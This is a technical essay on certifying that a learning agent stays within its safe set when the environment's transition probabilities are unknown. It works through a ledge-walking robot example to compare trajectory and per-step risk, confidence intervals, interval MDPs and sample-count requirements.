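# Certifying the safety of an agent that must learn its environment's transition probabilities

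## The safety claim and what the certifier does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by acting in an environment and observing what happens. Engineers use it to train walking robots, drones and trading software. Where a mistake could be serious, a certifier has to vouch for the agent before it operates, by stating the probability of harm over a given period and the evidence for that figure. The job would be routine if the certifier knew exactly how the environment responds to the agent, but usually nobody does, which is a large part of the reason for using a learning agent.

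The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (for example, where the robot stands and whether it is upright), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for each action in each state. These chances depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is its rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions. The safe set is the set of states in which the agent must remain, and a run violates safety if any of its states lies outside that set.

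An episodic task ends after a bounded number of steps and restarts from a known starting condition. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A continuing task has no end and no reset. Hugging Face's *Type of tasks* gives automated stock trading as an example. The difference affects the evidence as well as the stakes, because people who can return a fallen robot to the start can observe more than one fall.

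Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot carries parcels across a building by either of two routes. The short route runs along a ledge, where the robot falls off with probability p at each step. The long route avoids the ledge, and the robot never falls on it. A run lasts 1,000 steps on either route, and the safe set is every state in which the robot has not fallen. The claim to be certified is that the chance of a fall within 1,000 steps is at most 5%. The true value of p is 0.00001, an average of one fall per 100,000 steps on the ledge, but the certifier does not know this.

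### If somebody supplied the probabilities

If the certifier knew p, it would need only arithmetic to find the probability of staying safe. For a fixed policy, *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) describes how to calculate it backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. With one step left, it is the average of those values over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. The values for two steps follow from the values for one in the same way, and so on back to the start.

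Write V(k, s) for the chance of staying safe through k more steps from state s, π(a | s) for the chance that the policy picks action a, and P(s′ | s, a) for the transition probability. Then V(0, s) = 1 for every safe state, V(k, s) = 0 for every unsafe state, and for safe states

V(k+1, s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(k, s′).

The outer sum is needed because the policy may be random, as in *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025). *EigenSafe* also treats failure as permanent. A robot that leaves the safe set counts as failed even if it could return, so the chance of safety cannot rise as the run gets longer. In the paper's toy grid, the robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.6, moves to each of the other three neighbouring cells with probability 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1. A cell whose only unsafe neighbour is not in the intended direction therefore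 has V(1, s) = 0.9.

On the ledge, the recursion multiplies the chance of safety by 1 − p for each extra step, so V(1,000) = (1 − p)^1,000. With p = 0.00001, this is about 0.990, so the violation probability is just under 1%. The largest p that keeps V(1,000) at or above 0.95 is about 0.0000513. The robot meets the claim because its p is about a fifth of that limit.

Schmid and Lygeros also give the best and worst that any policy could do. Replace the average over actions by the maximum, and the recursion yields the highest achievable chance of safety; replace it by the minimum, and it yields the lowest. For the robot the best is 1, by the long route, and the worst is the 0.990 of a robot that never leaves the ledge. With a learning agent the worst case is probably the more useful of these numbers, since nobody has yet seen the policy the agent will have next week. If even the worst policy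 meets the claim, the certifier need not care what the agent learns. (People who work on verification usually compute the chance of reaching a bad state. The highest chance of reaching one is 1 minus the lowest chance of staying in the safe set, so a tool for either problem handles the other.)

These calculations take a lot of computation in a large environment. A floor of 10,000 cells with four moves per cell has 40,000 state-action pairs, each with its own distribution over next states. With continuous states, the sums become integrals, and the certifier usually has to use a grid or some other approximation. But a faster machine helps with these problems, because they are computational.

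### What is left without them

The recursion still holds when the transition probabilities p are unknown, but it can't be evaluated. This is the normal situation in reinforcement learning. For example, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of controlling an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, using trajectories sampled through experience.

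Trajectories provide counts. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times it landed in s′. The obvious estimate of the transition probability is the ratio N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), which Xiong, Du and Huang use in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. Because a transition probability does not depend on why the agent chose the action, counts gathered under one policy can help to judge another.

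But they help only where the first policy went. After a million steps along the long route, the estimate of p is still undefined, at zero divided by zero. The certifier can learn about the ledge only if some policy sends a robot along it.

Even then the ratio can be badly off. Ten full runs on the short route give 10,000 steps. With p at its true value, the chance of seeing no fall in those steps is about 90%. The estimate of p is then zero, and the recursion returns a violation probability of zero, which is wrong but harmless here. In the other 10% of cases there is at least one fall, so the estimate is at least 0.0001. The recursion then returns a violation probability of 9.5% or more, and the certifier rejects a robot that meets the claim. If p were instead 0.0001, the robot would break the claim by nearly a factor of two, yet ten runs would still pass without a fall about 37% of the time.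 A record of this length without a fall is therefore weak evidence either way. Before the count can support a claim, the certifier needs a confidence interval, a range that contains the true p with a stated confidence.

In a continuing task, if there is only one robot and a fall is final, the robot's count of falls is zero for as long as it is walking, whatever p is.

### What "safe with probability 95%" can mean

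The safety claim for the robot is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state in the run lies in the safe set. The violation probability δ is the allowed chance that a run leaves the safe set, here 5%. Paternain and colleagues define a safe policy this way and contrast it with a weaker definition from earlier work, which requires only that each step taken separately be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Many papers instead give the agent a cost for bad behaviour and require the expected total cost of a run to stay under a limit, a setting called the constrained MDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven formulations in common use, most of them variations on these ideas.

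Limiting the risk at each step can be very different from limiting the risk over a whole run. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of being outside the safe set at each of 1,000 steps, and can return after leaving. The expected number of unsafe steps per run is then one, but the probability that a run contains any unsafe step could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the unsafe steps cluster.

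| How the unsafe steps occur | Risk at each step | Expected unsafe steps per run | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in 1,000 is unsafe from start to finish, the rest never | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Each step is unsafe independently of the others | 0.1% | 1 | 63.2% |
| Every run is unsafe for exactly one step, at a random time | 0.1% | 1 | 100% |

Mixtures of the top and bottom rows produce every value in between. A certifier who verified only the per-step figure could not tell a policy that hardly ever fails from one that fails on every run.

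"0.1% risk per step" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The ledge's p is the chance that a robot still walking falls at this step. A p of 0.1% leads to a fall in 63.2% of runs, and clustering cannot change that figure. The table's 0.1% is the chance of *being* unsafe at a given time. When failure is permanent, as Jang and colleagues treat it, the chance of being in the failed state at the last step equals the chance of having failed at all, so a per-step claim about the final step is already a claim about the trajectory.

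If the whole trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, then so is each step in it. To bound the trajectory's risk from per-step risks, the certifier has to add them up, since the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances (Boole's inequality). Per-step risks of 0.1% over 1,000 steps add up to 100%, which is a useless bound. To certify a trajectory risk of at most 5% this way, with equal risk at each of the 1,000 steps, each step's risk must be at most 0.005%.

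If every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every safe step a cost of 0, the expected cost is the sum of the per-step risks, which is also the expected number of unsafe steps. By the same inequality, the trajectory risk is at most this number, as Wachi and colleagues prove. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees the 5% claim. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, express this limit as an average. In a run with steps numbered 0 to T, the expected share of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/(T+1), which for the robot is about 99.995%.

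The safety claim depends on the limit being that small. With a limit of 1, the bottom row of the table passes even though every run violates safety. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of constrained MDPs in general, because the constraint can hold while every trajectory contains violations, as long as the total stays within the limit. Xiong and colleagues add that when costs vary in severity, many mild steps can mask a very bad one in an expected total. They therefore count only the excess over a threshold at each step and don't let mild steps offset it.

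A small limit has the opposite fault. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can meet the trajectory claim and still fail the expected-cost version, and the ledge is a rather extreme case. A fallen robot stays fallen, so every remaining step of the run counts as unsafe. At the true p the expected cost is about 5 unsafe steps, a hundred times the limit of 0.05, for a robot whose violation probability is 1%. For the robot to pass, p would have to be about 0.0000001, some 500 times smaller than the trajectory claim requires. The designer can fix this by counting only the moment of the fall, which makes the expected cost equal the violation probability. This works because the state records whether the robot has already fallen. If it didn't, the designer would have to add that record.

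Many algorithms also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that later costs weigh less. This weakens the trajectory guarantee, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate by how much when the cost limit is discounted in the same way. Under their formula, a 5% guarantee over the robot's 1,000 steps loosens to about 8.6% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, a fairly common choice, the bound exceeds 100%, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

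People train on expected cost because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so standard learning algorithms can handle it. A trajectory constraint provides only one bit of information per run, safe or not. Mestres and colleagues report that training directly on the trajectory constraint tended to stall learning, possibly for that reason, so they trained their humanoid robot and their drone on an expected-cost version instead. A certifier will often receive a policy with an expected-cost result, and has to check the limit, the discount and what exactly incurs the cost before reading the result as a claim about trajectories.

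The differences disappear only at δ = 0. A policy that never leaves the safe set satisfies every version, and the certifier can check this knowing only the support, which is the set of transitions with probability above zero. The long route passes this test, but the short route fails it for any p above zero, even one in a trillion. A certifier who insists on zero violation therefore has to rule out the ledge.

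### Bad luck in the run and bad luck in the data

Suppose the certifier has enough data to report, with 99% confidence, that the robot violates safety in at most 5% of runs. The 5% is δ, which comes from randomness in the environment. Even if the certifier knew p exactly, the robot would still fall in just under 1% of runs. The 1% missing from the 99% confidence is the confidence error, α, the chance that unrepresentative data led the certifier to a false bound. A certificate must state both δ and α, along with the time span, the assumptions and the data. Theorists call results of this general form, with a stated error and confidence from a bounded number of samples, "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

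If the robot runs only once, δ and α can be merged into one figure with little loss, since the overall chance of a fall, counting the randomness of both the data and the run, is at most δ + α, or 6%. The distinction matters more when a thousand identical robots rely on one certificate. If the bound is true, the expected number of falls in their first thousand runs is at most 50. If the bound is false, it is false for all thousand robots, and the certificate puts no limit on the number of falls. More data can reduce α, or let the certifier claim a smaller δ at the same α, but it does not make the ledge less dangerous.

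Many papers write δ for the confidence error, whereas here it is the violation rate. Xiong and colleagues use it the first way, so their results that hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" describe the reliability of the learning procedure, not the violation rate. Mestres and colleagues use both quantities and keep them separate. In their analysis, each policy update adds a small chance that misleading samples caused an error. A hundred updates at 0.1% each can bring the confidence error to as much as 10%, while δ stays the same.

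### Safe once trained, or safe while training

The claim also has to specify which policy it covers, because learning changes the policy and a guarantee for the final one may not cover the earlier ones. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by whether their safety guarantee holds only after convergence or also during training. The algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) has the weaker guarantee, which ensures safety once the algorithm converges to a solution but not while it is learning. That may be enough if training takes place in a simulator, but a robot that learns on the real ledge also needs a guarantee that holds during training.

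Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that, without prior knowledge of safe actions, their agent cannot avoid every violation while it learns. It begins by treating all actions as safe and corrects itself as it counts the transitions it observes. They prove that the total violation grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, and that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. The average violation per step therefore goes to zero, although the total keeps rising. With a hundred times as many steps, the bound on the total is about ten times as large.

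Mestres and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming more. If the first policy meets the constraint, then with high probability every later policy in a fixed number of updates stays within a small margin of the constraint. They acknowledge that their hardware experiments did not satisfy some of the assumptions, including the number of sampled runs per update. Even a guarantee of this kind covers each policy only for the length of one run. Suppose the robot trains for 100 runs, all on the short route, with p at its true value. Every run meets the 5% claim comfortably, but the chance of at least one fall during training is about 63%, because the training lasts 100,000 steps and the claim covers only 1,000. Anyone who wants to limit falls during learning needs a separate claim that covers the whole learning period.

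Offline learning avoids this problem only during training. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without interacting with the environment, so Wachi and colleagues count such methods as inherently safe during training. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but if the recordings contain any information about p, a robot has already walked the ledge to produce them.

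## Bounding the risk from observed transitions

The usual way to turn counts of observed transitions into a bound on the risk is to put an interval around each estimated probability and then compute the risk in the worst environment that the intervals allow (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*). If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true risk can't be higher than the computed figure.

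Some people skip the intervals. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this by building safety filters from sampled transitions in three kinds of simulated environment, including a version of Pacman. Filters built on plain ratios frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Filters built on intervals met it, but with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to compute a filter.

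### From counts to intervals

Suppose the agent has taken an action n times in a given state and landed k times in a given next state, so that the estimate is p̂ = k/n. Each of these n visits is a toss of the same biased coin. If n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that p̂ is more than c away from the true probability by 2 exp(−2nc²). Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives the half-width of the interval:

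c = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

The interval runs from p̂ − c to p̂ + c, cut off at 0 and 1. With 10,000 visits and α = 0.0001, c is about 0.022. Halving c takes four times as many visits. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Hoeffding intervals and calls this common practice.

The main alternative is the exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson. Its upper end u is the value of the probability at which k or fewer landings in n visits would have a chance of only α/2. Its lower end l is the value at which k or more would have that chance:

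Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2 and Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) lⁱ (1 − l)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i visits out of n. If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = n, the upper end is 1. Statistical software solves both equations directly. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that the name "exact" is slightly misleading, since the chance of covering the true probability is often higher than 1 − α. It is never lower, which is what matters to a certifier. With several familiar textbook intervals, including the Wald interval and the uncorrected Wilson score interval, it can be lower.

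The certificate relies on the intervals for all transitions being correct at once. If there are m intervals, the certifier gives each an error probability of α/m. By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most α.

The count m depends on what the certifier knows about the map. Section 1's floor of 10,000 cells has 40,000 state-action pairs. If a move can end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, there are 200,000 transitions. If a move might end anywhere, there are 400 million. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the visits needed for a given half-width grow with ln(2/α), so dividing a total α of 5% among 200,000 intervals multiplies the visits per pair by about 4.3, and dividing it among 400 million multiplies them by about 6.4. These increases are surprisingly small, and the greater burden is having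 to visit all 40,000 pairs that many times.

A state-action pair with only one possible successor needs no interval, because its transition probability must be 1, so *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allocates none of the allowed error probability to such pairs. With two successors, one interval is enough because the two probabilities sum to 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this two-successor saving averaged about 5% on standard test models.

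### The worst environment that fits the data

The states, actions and intervals form an interval MDP. For each pair (s, a), 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions μ over next states, namely those whose entries all lie within their intervals. In a robust MDP, 𝒫(s, a) can be any set of distributions.

The certifier then reruns the recursion for the chance of staying safe, but at every step lets an imaginary adversary pick the worst distribution in the set. Write W(k, s) for the resulting worst-case chance of staying safe through k more steps. The values at the end of the run and in unsafe states are the same as before. For safe states

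W(k+1, s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ μ(s′) W(k, s′).

This one-step update is the robust Bellman operator for a fixed policy. As in the ordinary recursion, the certifier can replace the average over actions with a maximum or minimum to cover the best or worst policy.

A simple procedure computes the inner minimum. Each successor first gets the lower end of its interval. The remaining probability then goes to the most dangerous successor until it reaches its upper end, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until the total is 1. Suppose a move leads to a secure cell (safety 1) with estimated probability 0.78, to a riskier cell (safety 0.9) with 0.20, and to a fall (safety 0) with 0.02, and that every half-width is 0.08. The lower ends are 0.70, 0.12 and 0, which leaves 0.18 to distribute. The fall gets 0.10 and the riskier cell gets 0.08. The worst-case safety is therefore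 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.88, compared with 0.96 under the estimated probabilities.

If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, then W(T, s) is at most the true chance of staying safe for T steps, so the certifier can state 1 − W(T, s) in the certificate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The confidence error is α, the total divided among the intervals. It covers all policies at once, because the intervals describe the environment and their correctness does not depend on what the agent does. The certifier can therefore evaluate a new policy on the same data without increasing α, which a test of a single policy does not allow.

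The bound on risk is pessimistic because the adversary may choose a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same cell, although the real environment has only one per cell. The adversary may also make every cell as bad as its interval allows, even where cells are obviously similar.

### How the error grows with time

A small error in the estimated transition probabilities for one step can invalidate a safety claim about a thousand steps. To see how fast the effect of such errors grows, we can measure the error in each estimated distribution by its total variation distance from the true one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This distance equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. For the ledge, which has two outcomes, it is the absolute error in p.

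Suppose every estimated distribution P̂ is within ε of the true P. Let V̂ be the safety probability computed from the estimates, V the true one, and D(k) the largest gap between them in any state with k steps to go. At k = 0 there is no gap. For one more step, the gap for a given action splits into two parts:

Σₛ′ P̂(s′) V̂(k, s′) − Σₛ′ P(s′) V(k, s′) = Σₛ′ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] V̂(k, s′) + Σₛ′ P(s′) [V̂(k, s′) − V(k, s′)].

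The first part comes from using the wrong distribution at the current step. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 1, moving a total probability of ε from some states to others changes the average by at most ε. The second part is the gap from later steps, averaged over the next states, so it is at most D(k). Averaging over the policy's actions can't increase either part. Hence D(k+1) ≤ D(k) + ε, and after T steps the estimated safety probability is wrong by at most Tε.

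With n = 10,000 and α = 0.0001, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.022, so Tε reaches 1 after about 45 steps. Beyond that the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The robust recursion does slightly better, since a robot that falls with probability 0.022 at each step has about a 36% chance of lasting 45 steps. But its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about one in six billion, so ten thousand visits to the ledge are not enough to support the 1,000-step claim with this method.

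The bound is not just careless algebra. If the estimate of p is 0 and the truth is ε, the real error is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is very nearly Tε as long as Tε is small. (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues find a model error of the same form, T times a total variation distance, when they bound how much reward their filters might cost.)

In an episodic task, T is the length of a run, and the error returns to zero at each reset. In a continuing task, T has no limit, so any ε above zero eventually makes the bound vacuous, however much data the certifier has collected.

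### Why rare failures are the hard case

For the ledge there is a much more direct test. The robot meets the 5% claim if p is at most 0.0000513. A robot exactly at that limit walks n steps without falling with probability (1 − 0.0000513)ⁿ, and the certifier wants this to be at most α. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − 0.0000513),

which is about 58,400 steps for α = 5%. In whole runs, the certifier needs 59 without a fall, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is still above 5%. This is the zero-failure test. It is also the exact binomial bound with k = 0 and all of α placed on the upper end, which is fair here because nobody is harmed if p turns out lower than expected.

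The test protects people from a bad robot fairly well, but it often fails a good one. With p = 0.00001, the robot easily meets the claim, yet it has about a 44% chance of falling at least once in 58,400 steps and failing the test.

If a fallen robot can be put back at the start, the certifier can plan a longer test that tolerates some falls. With about 151,000 steps and at most three falls allowed, the confidence error is still 5%, and the good robot fails the test about 7% of the time. The certifier has to choose the test length and the number of falls allowed beforehand, because extending a test until the robot passes breaks the guarantee. This is a problem for certificates that people renew as they collect more data. In a continuing task with a single robot and no reset, only the zero-failure test is available, and a good robot falls off the ledge during that test 44% of the time.

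Engineers have long struggled with the same arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the most critical software usually lacks a rigorous demonstration that it meets its numerical safety target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that part of the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. The ledge is easier to certify, at least if the certifier picks the right bound.

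### Two billion visits or 180,000

Suppose the ledge's transition is one of 500 that share a total confidence error of 5%, so its own α is 0.0001. With Hoeffding and the Tε bound, the certifier needs 1,000 × ε to be at most 0.05, so ε can be at most 0.00005. The half-width formula then gives about two billion visits, which would take 63 years at one step per second. The exact binomial bound needs about 180,000 visits without a fall, which would take 50 hours at the same rate.

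The table gives the number of visits for each method, first if nobody sees a fall and then if the observed share of falls equals the true p of 0.00001. "In the recursion" means the certifier puts the upper end of the interval directly into the recursion instead of using Tε.

| Method | No falls observed | Falls at the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding with Tε | 2.0 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Hoeffding in the recursion | 1.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
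| Empirical Bernstein in the recursion | 450,000 | 880,000 |
| Exact binomial in the recursion | 180,000 | 310,000 |

The gap between the methods comes from the half-width of Hoeffding's interval, which depends on n and α but not on p̂. The interval therefore has to be wide enough for a fair coin, whose results vary the most. The variance of a single observation, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.00001 for the ledge, some 25,000 times less. The growth of error with time explains little of the gap, since dropping Tε saves very little. Placing all of α on the upper end also explains little, since it would only bring Hoeffding's 2.0 billion down to about 1.8 billion.

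When there are no falls, the upper end of the exact interval is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n. Hoeffding's is √(ln(2/α)/(2n)). To lower the limit on p by a factor of ten, the certifier needs ten times as many visits with the exact interval and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's. Rarer failures therefore require more visits, especially with Hoeffding's interval, and so do longer claims, because doubling T halves the p that the certifier can accept.

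Variance-aware bounds repair most of the damage. They replace the fair coin's variance with one estimated from the data. A common version, the empirical Bernstein bound, puts the true probability, with confidence error α, at most

√( 2v ln(2/α) / n ) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

above p̂, where v is the sample variance. If there are no falls, v is zero and only the second term remains. It shrinks like 1/n, as the exact interval does. Meggendorfer and colleagues advise against such methods for transition probabilities, because they beat Hoeffding only for probabilities away from 1/2, and then only with many samples. Neither condition is much of an obstacle on the ledge, where p is tiny and, with no falls and α = 0.0001, the empirical Bernstein bound is already the tighter one after about 110 visits. The exact interval is better still for a yes-or-no event like a fall. The Bernstein bound is useful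 mainly for quantities that take many values, such as a cost.

Published comparisons can make the exact interval's advantage look small. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that it reduced the required samples by a factor of only 1.28 on average, but that figure assumes the worst case for every transition, an estimate of 1/2, where the two intervals are nearly equally wide. They note that the exact interval is the better choice for estimates near 0 and 1, and estimates for rare failures are always near 0. Among more recent papers, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) both use the exact interval, the latter because it is typically tighter. Brorholt and colleagues instead get their guaranteed intervals from Hoeffding's inequality and found that these sometimes stayed too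 wide to be useful. By default they use a different estimator, which has no statistical guarantee.

The structure of the environment can also reduce the number of samples needed. Meggendorfer and colleagues leave out probabilities that cannot affect the property being checked. Together with the better intervals, this lets them match the older method's precision with far fewer samples. In the most favourable of their nine examples, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art when the certifier can keep drawing samples and checking the result.

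Pooling visits across cells would probably do the most to reduce the number of visits needed on the ledge. Suppose the ledge has 50 cells and the robot spends 20 of its 1,000 steps on each. If the certifier treats the cells as unrelated, each needs its own interval with α = 0.1%, which requires about 135,000 fall-free visits per cell, or 6.7 million in total. If the certifier knows that the surface is equally slippery everywhere, all the visits count towards one interval, and a total of 58,400 is again enough.

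Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to probabilities that are related without being equal. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is a known mixture of the two channels' reliabilities, and the mixture changes with the rover's position. Each interval rules out some combinations of the two reliabilities, and the combinations consistent with all the intervals form a much smaller set than the intervals alone would allow. Finding the best policy against this exact set is computationally intractable in general, so they enclose it in larger sets that are easier to handle. The larger sets still give valid bounds, and in their experiments they left substantially less uncertainty than ordinary intervals.

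All this depends on the assumed relation being true. If one cell of the ledge is icy, pooling hides it. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can sometimes detect a false assumption, because it may find that no combination of reliabilities fits all the intervals. If the assumed relation is true, this happens with probability at most α, so it is good evidence against the assumption when it does happen, although finding a combination that fits doesn't prove the assumption true.

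### What nobody has observed

A transition with a count of zero still has an interval whose upper end is above zero, so the certifier can show from counts alone that falls are rare, but not that they are impossible. To show that they are impossible, the certifier needs p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calculate that after ln(α)/ln(1 − p_min) visits the chance of having overlooked a given transition is at most α. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same count. This is the zero-failure test with p_min in place of the limit on p. If p_min were 0.00001, about 300,000 fall-free steps would rule out falls on the ledge at 95% confidence. A claim about 1,000 steps does not need p_min, because a small enough upper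 end is sufficient.

Knowing where transitions can lead still helps a lot. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of several standard models, once with the number of successors of each pair known and once with only p_min known. On a model of a wireless network, the upper and lower bounds met when the number of successors was known, but were still 0.87 apart when only p_min was.

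In the extreme case of a state-action pair with no visits, Schnitzer and colleagues give each transition the whole range from 0 to 1. The robust recursion then assumes the agent moves to the worst possible successor with certainty. If the certifier knows the possible successors and all of them are fairly safe, the estimated risk stays fairly low. On the ledge, one of the two successors is a fall, so the recursion treats an untried action there as a certain fall.

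A million fall-free steps along the long route would therefore certify, with 95% confidence, that this route has a violation probability of at most about 0.3% over 1,000 steps, but the ledge's worst-case safety would still be zero. A policy that took the long route in 19 runs out of 20 and the unvisited ledge in the other would use up the entire 5% risk allowance on the ledge run. A safety claim covering every policy would fail completely, because one such policy goes straight to the ledge.

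The first few visits barely tighten the bound on p. At 95% confidence, one step without a fall bounds p at 95%, ten steps at 26% and a hundred at 3%, and a robot with a 3% chance of falling at each step has practically no chance of lasting 1,000 steps. A robot has to walk the ledge tens of thousands of times before the certificate can include it, unless the certifier can relate the ledge to a surface where robots have already walked, as Schnitzer and colleagues relate one rover position to another.

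## Certifying safety up to a fixed time

The interval method needs data on every transition that could matter, and the ledge alone took tens of thousands of visits. A designer who cares about only one policy can skip estimating the transition probabilities and constrain how often that policy's runs are unsafe. In their analysis of this approach, Paternain and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep a whole run in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that a simpler constraint, on the average safety of single steps, is enough to ensure this. The guarantee covers the whole episode in an episodic task, but in a continuing task it covers only the steps up to a time the designer picks in advance.

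### Why use an average

Without the transition probabilities, a designer can still estimate the chance that a whole run is safe, by running the policy many times and counting the safe runs. Improving the policy is harder, and Paternain and colleagues see no straightforward way to optimise a policy against this probability. They replace it with an average over the steps 0 to T:

U = (1/(T+1)) · Σₜ P(the state at step t is safe).

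Each probability in the sum is the expected value of an indicator, which is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not. Like an expected cost, U therefore has the same form as expected reward, so a learning algorithm can treat safety as a bonus. Their own algorithm adjusts the size of this bonus during training. The probability of a safe run is the expected value of the product of all the indicators, which is zero if any step is unsafe, so it does not have the same form as expected reward.

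An average also lets the policy take its risks where they are most useful. Only the total risk is limited, so the robot could take its whole 5% in one slippery doorway. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026), engineers have traditionally split a whole-run constraint into one constraint per step, and some then repeatedly reallocate the risk between steps to make the result less strict.

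Chen and colleagues have since derived a formula that estimates, from sampled runs, how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy's parameters, so that this probability can be optimised directly. In the simplest version, a run with any unsafe step contributes nothing, so the policy learns about safety only from runs that were safe throughout. A second version also learns from runs that were safe for a while, but it needs an estimate of the chance of staying safe until the end. Using the average is therefore now mainly a convenience, although most work on safe reinforcement learning still constrains it.

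### From single steps to a whole run

Lemma 1 of Paternain and colleagues connects the average to the whole run. Let qₜ be the chance that the agent is outside the safe set at step t. Give each step a positive weight wₜ, where the weights never increase with time and have a finite total. Pick a last step K to protect, and a positive number w′ no larger than w_K. The lemma states that if

Σₜ wₜ(1 − qₜ) ≥ Σₜ wₜ − w′δ,

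with both sums over all steps, then the agent is safe at every step from 0 to K with probability at least 1 − δ.

To prove it, cancel the total weight on both sides, which leaves

Σₜ wₜqₜ ≤ w′δ.

No term on the left is negative, so cutting the sum off after step K can only make it smaller:

w₀q₀ + … + w_K q_K ≤ w′δ.

The weights never increase, so every weight in this shorter sum is at least w_K. Replacing them all with w_K again can only make the left side smaller, which gives w_K(q₀ + … + q_K) ≤ w′δ. Now divide by w_K and use the fact that w′ is no larger than w_K:

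q₀ + … + q_K ≤ (w′/w_K)δ ≤ δ.

By the union bound, the chance of at least one unsafe step up to K is at most the sum on the left, and therefore at most δ. The proof does not depend on the transition probabilities or require the steps to be independent.

### Episodic tasks

For an episode with steps 0 to T, give every step the weight 1/(T+1), let w′ be the same number, and protect every step by setting K = T. The weights add up to 1, so the lemma's condition becomes

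U ≥ 1 − δ/(T+1),

and any policy that satisfies it keeps the whole episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Theorem 1. For δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the average risk per step can be at most 0.05/1,001, or about 0.00005.

Relaxing this limit requires knowing more about the environment. A policy that is unsafe for exactly one step in 5.1% of its runs breaks the claim, even though its average risk per step is only about 0.000051.

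Theorem 1 also gives a condition under which some policy meets the constraint. If a policy keeps the whole episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ/(T+1), then each of its steps is at least that safe, and so is their average. This is rather demanding, since a designer who wants a 5% risk has to know that a policy with a 0.005% risk exists. In the robot's building the long route is such a policy. (To be sure of finding a solution in training, Paternain and colleagues need one that is slightly safer still.)

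If there are several hazards, the designer can give each one its own safe set and its own δ. Each guarantee then covers only its own hazard, so with a δ of 5% for the ledge and 5% for a busy doorway, up to 10% of runs could leave at least one safe set.

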